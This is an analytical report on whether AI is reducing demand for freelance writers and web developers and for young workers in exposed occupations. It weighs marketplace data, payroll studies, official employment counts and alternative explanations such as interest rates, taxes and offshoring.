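A client who leaves Upwork to hire a trusted writer directly looks the same in the data as one who has switched to ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues doubt that much of the missing work moved elsewhere, citing earlier research which suggests that freelancers rarely work on several platforms and that online hiring is a poor substitute for offline hiring. That research dates from 2017, well before clients had ChatGPT.

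In some cases, the reason is fairly clear. Zhu describes freelance writers in Kenya who made a living writing essays for students, mostly in the United States. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, demand for their work and their pay had both fallen sharply, as students used the chatbot instead. Few business clients have needs that are so easy to meet. A shop needs product descriptions that are accurate and persuade people to buy, while a student is finished with an essay once it is handed in.

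Hui and colleagues also warn against applying their figures to salaried work, which is slower to adjust.

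## Are clients now building websites and writing copy without hiring anyone?

Some clients are. Freelance marketplaces have fewer posts for web development and writing than they did a year ago, and companies that sell AI website builders report rapid growth. No dataset tracks clients who use AI instead of hiring someone, so researchers have to infer this shift from the drop in orders. The data here run into 2026 and, unlike the first marketplace studies, cover the period when coding agents spread.

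### What clients ask for on Upwork

In the most detailed study, which OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, Chin and colleagues compared the mix of posts on Upwork in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Web development's share of all posts fell by 1.98 percentage points, the largest fall they list. The share for web and mobile design fell by 0.68 points and content writing by 0.57, while mobile development rose by 2.27 points and video and animation by 1.38.

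A category's share of posts can fall while its number of posts rises, or the reverse, if the total number of posts changes. Chin and colleagues give shares but not totals, but other companies count Upwork's public posts. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a count by the data company Vollna in which total posts fell by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. If that is the change from a year earlier, the shares imply roughly the following numbers.

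| Category | Share, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Implied change in number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +14% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | −6% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −29% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −44% |

Video's share of posts rose, although the number of video posts probably fell. Content writing's share fell by only about half a percentage point, but that was almost a third of its share, and the number of content writing posts may have fallen by nearly half. Web development's share fell as the total number of posts shrank, so the number of web development posts must have fallen by more than 19%.

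The gain in mobile development is about as large as the loss in web development. This may be because some clients ordered apps instead of websites, or because Upwork started to sort similar projects differently, rather than because clients replaced freelancers with AI.

Other counts also show a fall in writing jobs. Vollna's figures for 2025, based on more than 2.2 million posts, show writing down 32%, translation down 20%, web and mobile development down 13%, and design up 0.5%, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. By contrast, *Humans Strike Back* (2025), from the rival marketplace Freelancer, reports a 25.2% jump in communications jobs in the second quarter of 2025. The company's chief executive took this as a sign that AI had made human creativity more valuable, but the figure covers one quarter on one site,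 and communications includes more than copywriting.

### ChatGPT use and freelance demand

Chin and colleagues also sampled 36,896 conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI model sorted them into Upwork's work categories. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but about 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. For professional and business writing, the shares were 10.2% and 0.4%.

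To see whether heavy ChatGPT use went with weaker demand for freelancers, they gave each category a score:

intensity = ln(share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 ÷ share of Upwork posts in early 2023)

A score above zero means that the work was more common in ChatGPT than it had been on Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025, 43 of the 63 categories fit a pattern of substitution, because they either had a high score and lost share of Upwork posts or had a low score and gained share. Six had a high score but gained share, and 14 had a low score but lost share.

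If ChatGPT use had nothing to do with demand, roughly half of the categories would fit the pattern by chance, so there is probably some connection. The calculation doesn't explain the pattern either. Both measures divide by the same early-2023 share, so a category that happened to be unusually busy then would get a low score and also appear to shrink, which is the opposite of the pattern.

The connection still doesn't show that anyone switched from a freelancer to ChatGPT, because the two datasets are not matched. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a blog post may be a shop owner who used to pay a writer, a hobbyist, an employee whose job includes writing, or even a freelancer finishing an Upwork job. The sample includes personal conversations as well as work, and nobody knows how many of these people had ever posted a job.

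Web development doesn't fit the pattern. It accounted for only 0.46% of ChatGPT conversations, yet its share of Upwork fell more than any other category's in the 2026 comparison. One possible reason is that people who build sites with AI use tools such as Lovable, which the sample doesn't include. Conversation counts also understate the work involved, since a conversation that produces a whole website counts the same as one that produces a two-line email.

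A conclusion that AI reorganises freelance work suits both OpenAI and Upwork. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and would prefer not to be known for destroying jobs, while Upwork needs investors and freelancers to believe that clients will keep hiring. The summary of OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which announced the study, mentions larger budgets for AI-related projects but not the fall in web development. The full study does report the falls, and Chin and colleagues state that their comparisons do not identify causes.

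### Posts that ask for AI

Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were about 70% higher for posts that ask for AI than for other posts, and 52% higher when compared within the same category and month. AI-related hourly contracts have 41% more hours and a 1.5% higher rate, so they are worth about 43% more (1.41 × 1.015) if clients pay what they post, which is close to the gap in fixed-price budgets. Most of the extra money therefore seems to pay for more work, and a freelancer who moves into AI projects probably won't earn much more per hour.

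The comparison group also includes many projects that involve AI. In an Upwork survey, nearly half of freelancers said their most recent project had involved AI, but only 16% of posts mentioned it, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. The study therefore compares clients who mention AI with clients who don't.

Huxiu reports that in early 2026, Upwork clients started 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative work than a year before, but the average contract brought in 13% less. Total income from these contracts therefore rose by about 65%. Income from simpler work that consists mostly of running AI tools fell by 28%.

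### Fewer buyers who spend more

Upwork reported 763,000 active clients in the second quarter of 2026, 4% fewer than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS. Clients spent $966.4 million that quarter, down 3.6%. But average spending per client rose 5% to a record $5,230, and the average hourly contract reached a record 100 hours.

Total spending was $914 million in the third quarter, according to Upwork (2026). Spending on AI-related work grew by more than 22%, to a rate of roughly $330 million a year. These figures imply that spending on everything else fell by 5% to 6%. Upwork describes the change as a shift toward more complex work and larger clients.

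Fiverr, which started as a marketplace for small jobs, has lost more buyers. Its active buyers fell from 4.3 million in late 2022 to 3.1 million in December 2025, according to the Financial Express. Over about the same period, average annual spending per buyer rose from $242 to $342. Multiplying the two gives total spending of about $1.04 billion at the start and $1.06 billion at the end, so sales stayed roughly flat, before adjusting for inflation, even though Fiverr lost more than a quarter of its buyers.

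Average spending per buyer rises when small buyers leave, even if the remaining buyers spend no more. The loss of buyers up to 2025 therefore affected people who sold simple logos much more than it affected freelancers as a whole.

In 2026, larger orders no longer made up for Fiverr's loss of buyers. Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers in the second quarter than a year earlier, Huxiu reports, although 13% more clients completed projects worth $1,000 or more. Its revenue fell by 10%, according to *The Upwork market in Q2 2026* (Ovcharenko, 2026).

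### AI and other causes

Upwork's management blames AI for part of the decline. It had estimated that about 10% of spending on the platform was for work more exposed to automation. In August, the chief executive, Hayden Brown, told analysts that this work was disappearing faster than the company had expected. Earlier in the year, the company had said that contracts of $500 or less were affected most.

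Brown also blamed changes to Google's search results, which send Upwork fewer new clients. The loss is largest among people who search for a service without naming Upwork. If AI summaries are keeping these people on Google, freelancers are losing work because of AI even when clients don't use it to do the work themselves. Upwork's forecast also assumed no improvement in a weak labour market.

Ovcharenko, whose company GigRadar sells software for bidding on Upwork jobs, counted 448,118 posts in the second quarter of 2026, 14.2% fewer than in the first quarter and 27% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. He tested whether AI was mostly replacing small, simple jobs, in which case the cheapest posts should have fallen most.

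| Posts, second quarter of 2026 | Change from first quarter |
|---|---|
| Fixed price under $100 | −12.2% |
| Fixed price over $5,000 | −18.8% |
| Entry level | −10.9% |
| Expert level | −19.1% |
| Work that needs a person live, such as telemarketing | −1.6% |
| Work delivered as a file | −19.9% |

The first four rows don't fit well with the simple explanation that AI is replacing cheap work. The median budget for jobs under $500 also barely changed, at about $75. Posts by French clients fell by 31% and by British clients by 18%, while posts by Pakistani clients rose by 6%. Ovcharenko thinks an economic slowdown in rich countries explains this better than AI does.

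The last two rows are harder to explain by a slowdown, because there is no obvious reason it would hit presentation design (down 39%) and wireframes and mockups (down 37%) but spare telemarketing. AI could also have caused some of the fall in expensive posts. A client who would have posted a $5,000 website job may now build the site with an agent and post only a $90 job to fix the contact form.

The comparison covers only one quarter, and cheap work may have disappeared before then. In Vollna's figures, entry-level posts shrank from nearly 15% of the market in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025. The number of entry-level posts then fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the number of all posts fell by 19.1%.

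The category Ovcharenko calls web development had roughly 24,500 fewer posts in the second quarter than in the first, about a third of the posts lost. The category also includes mobile apps and other software, so it's a poor measure of demand for simple websites.

### The reported collapse in WordPress jobs

In October 2026, *The collapse of web coding gigs is getting ugly* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, reported that job posts for WordPress, PHP and HTML had dropped by more than 50%. WordPress is the most widely used system for running websites, and PHP is the language it is written in. The article also reported that 53% of small-business owners were creating their own websites with AI, and that AI builders had saved owners an average of $850.

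These figures are not much use as evidence because it is unclear who collected them or how, how many owners answered, who paid for the survey, or which marketplace and dates the job posts came from. TechRadar tagged the article "Bluehost", a web host that sells AI website tools, but the tag doesn't establish that Bluehost supplied the figures.

The 53% looks high compared with surveys whose samples are known. In May 2026, Bluehost's *State of Small Business AI Confidence '26* (2026) surveyed 350 US owners of businesses with up to 50 employees. Only 9% used an AI site builder, although 73% used ChatGPT and some of them may have made a website with it. Clutch, a directory of agencies, reported in 2025 that outside companies or freelancers had developed 45% of small-business websites, in-house teams 37% and the owners themselves 8%. The 53% might be a share of only the people who had recently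 made a site, or it might include anyone who had used AI for part of one.

A large fall in WordPress posts is plausible, but AI would not be the only cause. *WordPress Drops To 38.4% Of The Web* (Southern, 2026) reports that WordPress ran 38.4% of websites in November 2026, nearly five percentage points less than a year earlier. Its share fell by about 11% in relative terms, and no other platform gained much. Some owners may have moved to AI-built sites that don't use WordPress or a similar platform, though the market-share figures don't measure this.

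The way marketplaces label jobs can also distort a count of skills. Ovcharenko found that the number of older skill tags per Upwork job fell by 15% during the second quarter of 2026. If the number of posts falls by 19% and each post carries 15% fewer tags, the number of posts tagged "PHP" falls by about 31% without any change specific to PHP. Whether this affected the figures in TechRadar depends on where they came from.

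The $850 saving is a loss to freelancers only if the owner would otherwise have paid someone. Owners asked what they saved may give the price of a website they would never have bought.

### Would users of AI builders have hired a developer?

Hostinger, a web host, says its AI builder, Horizons, has had a million users, and that 93% to 95% of them had no paid web presence before. The trade site webhosting.today, which reports these figures, notes that nobody has audited them. The median user published a first site within 0.8 days.

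Hostinger's figures suggest that its builder mostly serves people who would not have hired a freelancer, but they don't separate those people from clients freelancers have lost. Freelancers have always built sites for businesses that had none. A new plumber who would have paid a freelancer $1,000 for a site but uses Horizons instead is a lost client, yet still counts among the 93% who had no website before.

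Suppose 94 out of every 100 people who use the builder had no site before, and 10 of those 94 would otherwise have hired someone. Freelancers and agencies would then have lost at least ten orders, even though most users are new to having a site. If each order was worth $1,000, the loss across a million users would be $100 million, or about a tenth of what clients spend on Upwork in a quarter. The true share of users who would have hired someone could be far from 10%, and some users never publish anything.

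Clutch's figure of 45% for outsourced websites is probably too high for people who have put off getting a website, since they are likely to be less willing to pay for one than people who already have one. Hostinger's *AI website builder statistics 2026* reports that nearly one in three small businesses has no website, and that 87% of owners intend to create one. If price or effort stopped them before, most of their AI-built sites would not otherwise exist and so take no work from anyone. However, Hostinger sells AI website builders, and owners who say they intend to create a site may not do so.

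Clients who start with AI sometimes pay for help later. Brown told analysts that Upwork's clients were hiring people to turn AI-generated code into working websites and to improve machine translations. Huxiu cites Upwork research in which job posts for repairing or finishing AI output rose by 70% in a year, and those in software reached 8.3 times their 2023 level. Such posts were probably rare in 2023, so even a large increase may not replace many of the lost commissions. Repairing a site also tends to take fewer hours than building one.

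#### Job cuts at the website builders

The companies that sold earlier self-service tools have also cut staff. In May 2026, Wix cut about 1,000 jobs, or 20% of its workforce, and Webflow cut about 140, or an estimated 8%. Most of Wix's customers were already building their own sites, so these cuts are weak evidence that AI is replacing web designers.

Wix's chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, attributed the company's job cuts to AI, which he said was changing how companies are built, and to the exchange rate. More than 60% of Wix's employees are in Israel, where the company pays them in shekels, while nearly all its revenue is in dollars. Wix expected the stronger shekel to add $64 million to its costs in 2026, or $64,000 for every job it cut.

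Wix's revenue in the first quarter was 14.3% higher than a year earlier, though it lost $57.5 million. Base44, an AI app builder that Wix bought in 2025, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $150 million a year by May 2026. Base44's growth is better evidence of rising self-service than the job cuts are, but it doesn't show how many of its users would otherwise have paid a developer. Webflow, which had no similar currency problem, presented its cuts as part of a move toward marketing tools for large companies.

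### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures what AI agents could do, whereas marketplace data record what clients have done. Agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

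The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client's chance of success therefore depends heavily on the model they use.

AI doesn't have to pass most projects before clients have a reason to try it first. Suppose a freelancer charges P for a job, one attempt with AI costs c, including the client's time to check it, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If the client hires the freelancer whenever AI fails, the expected cost is

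c + (1 − p) × P

Trying AI first saves a client money on average if the chance that it succeeds is greater than the cost of the attempt divided by the price of hiring someone. If the attempt costs $100 and hiring someone costs $1,000, the chance of success must be above 10%.

| Chance that AI succeeds | Expected cost of trying AI first | Compared with hiring at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,075 | $75 more |
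| 21% | $890 | $110 less |
| 41.3% | $687 | $313 less |

At these invented prices, using the best agent went from wasting money to saving almost a third in about a year. Freelancers would lose 41% of such orders, even though AI still failed at most of them.

The calculation assumes that the client can tell a good result from a bad one. The index uses evaluators who compare each result with a professional's version. A plumber has neither, and may publish a site whose booking form loses one in ten enquiries. Clients who know they can't judge the work have a reason to keep paying someone who can.

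A pass in the index also leaves out some of what a freelancer sells, namely agreeing the brief, later revisions and maintenance. Freelancers can use the same agent too. If it produces a good five-page site from a clear brief, a plumber might run it alone or pay a freelancer $400 to run it and take responsibility for the result. The index counts both as the same pass.

Fable 5.2's 41% score is an average over many kinds of project, so its rate for brochure websites or product descriptions could be much higher or lower. Clients did not have access to Fable 5.2 in the first half of 2026, so the fall in Upwork posts during that period reflects weaker agents.

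## Has employment of developers, web designers and writers fallen?

US employers employed more software developers and web designers in 2025 than in 2022, but fewer computer programmers and web developers. Payroll records through June 2026 show no general loss of jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. However, employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for those jobs, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

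### Official counts

The latest official figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers.

| Occupation | Employees, May 2025 | Change since May 2022 | Mean pay, May 2025 | Change in mean pay since May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | +10% | $148,100 | +11% |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | −31% | $105,170 | +2% |
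| Web developers | 70,190 | −21% | $98,770 | +13% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 113,330 | +16% | $117,490 | +15% |
| Editors | 91,690 | | $90,060 | |
| Writers and authors | 47,940 | | $86,090 | |

The 2022 figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023), which doesn't cover writers or editors. The underlying survey excludes the self-employed, so it would miss most of any decline in writing work.

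Mean pay across all US occupations rose by 13% over the same three years, before adjusting for inflation. Programmers' pay lagged far behind that average, while web developers' pay kept up with it even though the number of web developers fell by a fifth. Individual web developers may not have received normal raises, since average pay also rises when employers stop hiring beginners.

These counts are also a poor measure of the effect of coding agents. The May 2025 estimates combine six survey rounds from November 2022 to May 2025, and only the last took place after agents appeared in early 2025.

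### Blurred job titles

Some of the changes in the table may reflect changes in job titles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes programmers as people who write, modify and test code, and software developers as people who design applications, but many people do both. If AI writes more of the code, an employer could reasonably change a programmer's title to software developer. Combined employment in the two groups grew by 7%.

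Employers had about 18,400 fewer web developers in 2025 than in 2022 but about 16,000 more web designers, so the combined total fell by only 1%. Employers may have shifted from people who build sites to people who design them, or they may have relabelled people who do both.

Neither group includes workers in other occupations who make websites, such as marketing assistants who build pages with AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of web developers to grow by 4% from 2025 to 2035 and the number of designers by 6%, but warns that AI may slow this growth, partly by letting people in other occupations do basic web development.

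Data USA's *Computer programmers* counts 297,506 programmers in 2024, more than three times the employer survey's figure for 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from how each source classifies workers. Because the occupation is so hard to define, a 31% fall is weak evidence that AI replaced programmers.

### The payroll study

Payroll records are more up to date and show workers' ages. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. The paper follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by their Eloundou exposure score.

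From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there would now be 110 if those jobs had kept pace. Instead there are 89, and

1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.19

Nearly half of this 19% gap, the study's headline figure, comes from growth in other jobs, so the gap does not mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed jobs were dismissed.

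The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The first version of the study reported 13%, but that figure came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so the comparable increase over the year is 4 percentage points, not 6.

Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. A large change among young workers barely affects the total because there are so few of them. Workers in this age group held 7.4% of jobs in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses a similar sample. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so an 11% fall there removes roughly 0.5% of all jobs (7.4% × 57% × 11%).

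The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left these jobs also fell, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. One would expect this pattern if employers respond to AI by leaving vacancies unfilled, but any hiring slowdown would also produce it.

#### Automation and complementarity

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' most direct evidence of substitution comes from comparing employment with how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models as automated, where users hand over a whole task, or collaborative, where they work on it with the AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. Collaborative use was not significantly related to young workers' employment, and was associated with slightly faster growth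 among workers in their forties.

Interest rates or a general slump would not obviously produce this pattern. However, people may hand whole tasks to AI mainly in jobs with simple, standard work, and employers might have been cutting those jobs anyway. The data also come from users of one company's AI.

Base pay changed little by age or exposure. The payroll data exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in software, so employers may have cut pay in ways the study can't detect.

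### Young software developers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates some of these results every month. As of October 2026, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen a lot since ChatGPT's launch. It had fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. The decline among younger developers is consistent with the official count, which shows total employment growing, but it would be easy to miss without data on age.

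The 19% gap is for the whole of the most exposed group, which includes customer service representatives, accountants and receptionists as well as developers. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists web developers, programmers and writers among the most exposed occupations, but the Lab's dashboard has no separate series for any of these three.

Some of the decline in software employment predates coding agents. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the employment decline in occupations exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

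For a while after ChatGPT's launch, young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay. If employers had simply wanted fewer young developers, it should have grown more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may have cut back most on their lowest-paid hires, which would raise the average. They also suggest that fewer young people may have been available for these jobs, which would reduce employment without any fall in demand.

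### How much of the gap remains after adjustments?

The researchers call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. In their summary of the August revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

The researchers tested several alternatives by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records going back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

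| Adjusted for | Shortfall in the most exposed jobs, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work offered in job ads | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

#### Education

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and the interval then includes zero. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, while graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the unadjusted estimate includes that harm as if AI had caused it.

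But AI may be especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

They also split occupations by the share of workers with degrees. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, with only small differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Where fewer than 30% do, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. The evidence that AI reduced employment is therefore stronger for office jobs that don't require a degree than for graduate jobs, which presumably include most software development.

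#### Other samples

The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. From 2022 to 2024, employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind employment in the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. Part of the difference between the two sources may be because the Census Bureau revised its migration estimates, which changed how the 2024 survey weights its respondents.

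The two sources give close estimates for professional, information and financial services, the broad sector that includes most software companies. The gap there is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey, although the survey's interval runs from 7 to 35. The estimates differ mostly for education, health and public administration.

ADP's sample consists mainly of larger firms, and few have under ten employees, so it misses freelancers and most small web agencies. If young designers who would once have joined a large company now work for a startup, the study counts the fall in employment at the large company but not the job at the startup.

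### Employers that adopted AI

Other studies compare employers that use AI with those that don't. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises two such studies, whose results conflict.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used U.S. résumés and job ads and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment barely changed. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, and ads for junior jobs increasingly left out tasks that AI can do.

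In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same divergence by age as in the ADP data. But the changes at firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, employment would probably have fallen more at the firms that encouraged its use.

The Danish result is evidence against a large effect, but whether a firm encourages AI use may be a weak measure of how much its staff use it. Suppose AI cuts junior hiring by 20% at a firm where everyone uses it, and by proportionally less where fewer people do. If 80% of staff use it at firms that encourage it and 60% at other firms, hiring falls by 16% and 12%. Comparing the two groups would show only the 4-point difference. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, even if their staff don't use it yet.

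The American result could be biased in the opposite direction and overstate the harm from AI, because pressure to cut costs might lead a company both to adopt AI and to stop hiring juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026) with setting out these problems.

ADP removes the names of firms from its data, so the payroll study can't be used to identify which ones adopted AI. The closest available test uses Anthropic's data on Claude use by state. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and the fall was smallest in those that use it least. But states that use Claude heavily probably also have more technology companies, so a technology slump could produce a similar pattern.

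#### Whole economies

Studies of total employment mostly find little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale, using the government's monthly household survey, found little relationship between exposure to AI and employment. A follow-up that accounted for other differences between occupations found the same. Johnston and Makridis, using data through 2024, found that employment had grown in more exposed sectors.

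These findings are compatible with the payroll study, which also finds little change in total employment. The household survey is too small to track young workers in individual occupations reliably, so it can't confirm or rule out the 19% gap.

Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, used government records that cover far more employers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, early-career hiring fell in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's launch, though some of the trends may have started earlier. The speed of the fall is a reason to doubt that AI caused it, since few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months.

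### What employers advertise for

Vacancies should respond to AI sooner than payrolls do. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) studied a sample of 9.4 million of the 188 million US job ads that employers posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to extract the tasks in each ad and classify them by whether generative AI could greatly reduce the time they take. They then calculated an exposure score for each ad rather than for each occupation.

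Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they change what the jobs involve. If s is a job type's share of all ads and e is its average exposure, the change in overall exposure is

ΔE = Σ Δs · e + Σ s · Δe + Σ Δs · Δe

The first term measures the shift between jobs, the second the redesign of jobs, and the third the overlap between them. In an invented example, an agency posts five ads for web developers with an exposure of 80% and five for account managers with an exposure of 40%, so the average is 60%. A year later, it posts four ads for developers, now at 70%, and six for account managers, still at 40%. The average falls by 8 points to 52%. The shift between jobs lowers it by 4 points, redesign lowers it by 5, and the overlap raises it by 1.

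From the third quarter of 2023, the shift between jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure across all ads and 71% in ads for senior jobs. Redesign accounted for 39% across all ads. Junior ads changed in both ways, so junior developers may find fewer openings of the usual kind and different tasks in those that remain.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as employers reorganising work around AI. But exposure stopped rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and partly recovered after 2023. Information and professional services are among the most exposed sectors, so a slump in technology hiring would lower average exposure too. The study measures the mix of job ads, not their number, so average exposure could fall while employers advertised more jobs of every kind.

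Job ads may be becoming a less reliable measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton in which AI led employers to post more ads with less intention of hiring. Employers may also use AI to write the ads, which could change the tasks listed without changing the job. The data end in June 2025, so they cover only the first months of coding agents.

### Other explanations for weak junior hiring

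Higher interest rates, a correction after the pandemic, a tax change and offshoring could each have reduced the hiring of young developers. Some of these would affect a whole firm, so researchers can partly account for them by comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firm. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this, young workers' employment still tended to fall in the most exposed jobs, but the size and precision of the estimates varied between samples. The results also changed when the team cleaned the data differently.

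#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched. Higher borrowing costs could have led companies to postpone new software and the hiring for it. But the gap is still 18 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept growing after rates peaked and then fell.

The adjustment is weaker than it looks because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rate changes before 2020. Those responses mostly reflect industries that make goods, such as construction, so the adjustment may miss the effect on software startups that depend on investors. Payroll records linked to firms' debts and funding would provide a better test. If interest rates caused the decline, junior hiring should have fallen most, and recovered first, at firms that rely on outside money.

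#### Hiring during the pandemic

Some of the later weakness was a return to normal after the pandemic hiring boom. Young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs before peaking in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the boom. The other 17 points took relative employment well below its pre-boom level, which a simple correction would not explain.

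Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated their analysis without computer occupations, and the shortfall stayed at 19 points in the sample they used for this test. It was 17 points without technology firms. Over-hiring in technology can't explain the gap across the whole economy, but it could still explain much of the fall among young developers, because the analysis without computer occupations leaves them out. A more useful test would compare young developers at companies that grew rapidly in 2021 with those at other companies.

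#### The tax on research spending

From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. Suppose a startup earns $1 million and spends it all on developers. If it can deduct only $100,000 in the first year, it owes tax on $900,000 despite having made no profit, which gives it good reason to hire fewer developers.

The payroll study tests the tax explanation only by excluding technology firms and computer occupations, so the result again provides little evidence about developers. Two other facts count against tax as the main cause. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, yet the gap between younger and older workers has continued to widen. Denmark, where the US rule doesn't apply, shows a similar divergence.

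Tax records linked to payrolls would show whether the companies with the largest extra tax bills cut the most developers. Universities and government agencies, which don't pay tax on profits, would make a useful comparison group.

#### Offshoring and remote work

Companies that learned to manage developers remotely during the pandemic may have realised that they could hire them abroad for less. This would reduce junior hiring in the United States even without AI. Offshoring could also affect many of the same jobs as AI, because work done entirely on a computer is often both easy to move abroad and highly exposed to AI.

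Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell behind even in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home. They conclude that offshoring and remote work can't be the only causes. But these jobs include bank tellers and receptionists, so the test provides little information about software or web design.

Researchers could separate the effects of offshoring and AI using employment records from companies with staff in several countries. If a company moves junior development abroad, its foreign junior staff should grow as its American junior staff shrinks. If AI does the work, both groups should shrink, or at least grow more slowly.

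Remote work could also reduce junior hiring without moving jobs abroad, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Fortune (2026) reports that a New York Fed study by Emanuel and co-authors attributes much of the rise in youth unemployment to remote work. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could account for the link between AI exposure and the falling share of juniors among new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as ADP data allowed and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall.

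The difference may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job ads. They identified juniors partly by their role, while juniors in the ADP records are defined by age. Applying both definitions to the same people would help settle the disagreement.

To separate the effect of AI from all these other explanations at once, researchers would need monthly records of every worker's age and occupation, linked to each employer's AI spending, borrowing and payroll abroad.

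## How are workers adapting, and who bears the losses?

Freelancers have adapted to AI by changing fields, bidding for different jobs and using the tools themselves. Writers and translators have the best-documented losses. Clients have probably gained most, since they can buy the same work for less or do it without hiring anyone. However, researchers have not measured how much of the saving clients keep.

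### Moving to other fields

*Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2026) studied freelancers already active on a large marketplace when ChatGPT launched. It used difference-in-differences to compare people whose skills were more and less exposed to AI. The more exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and aimed more of their bids at higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to reduce their bidding, change fields or shift toward higher-value contracts. The researchers attribute this to skills tied to one field, which make it harder to leave. A legal translator's ten years of experience, for example, would be of little use in developing mobile apps.

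The available numbers come from an earlier version of the study, which covered 312,143 freelancers and about 6.6 million monthly records, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. After ChatGPT's launch, established freelancers submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids for nearly a year, while total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady.

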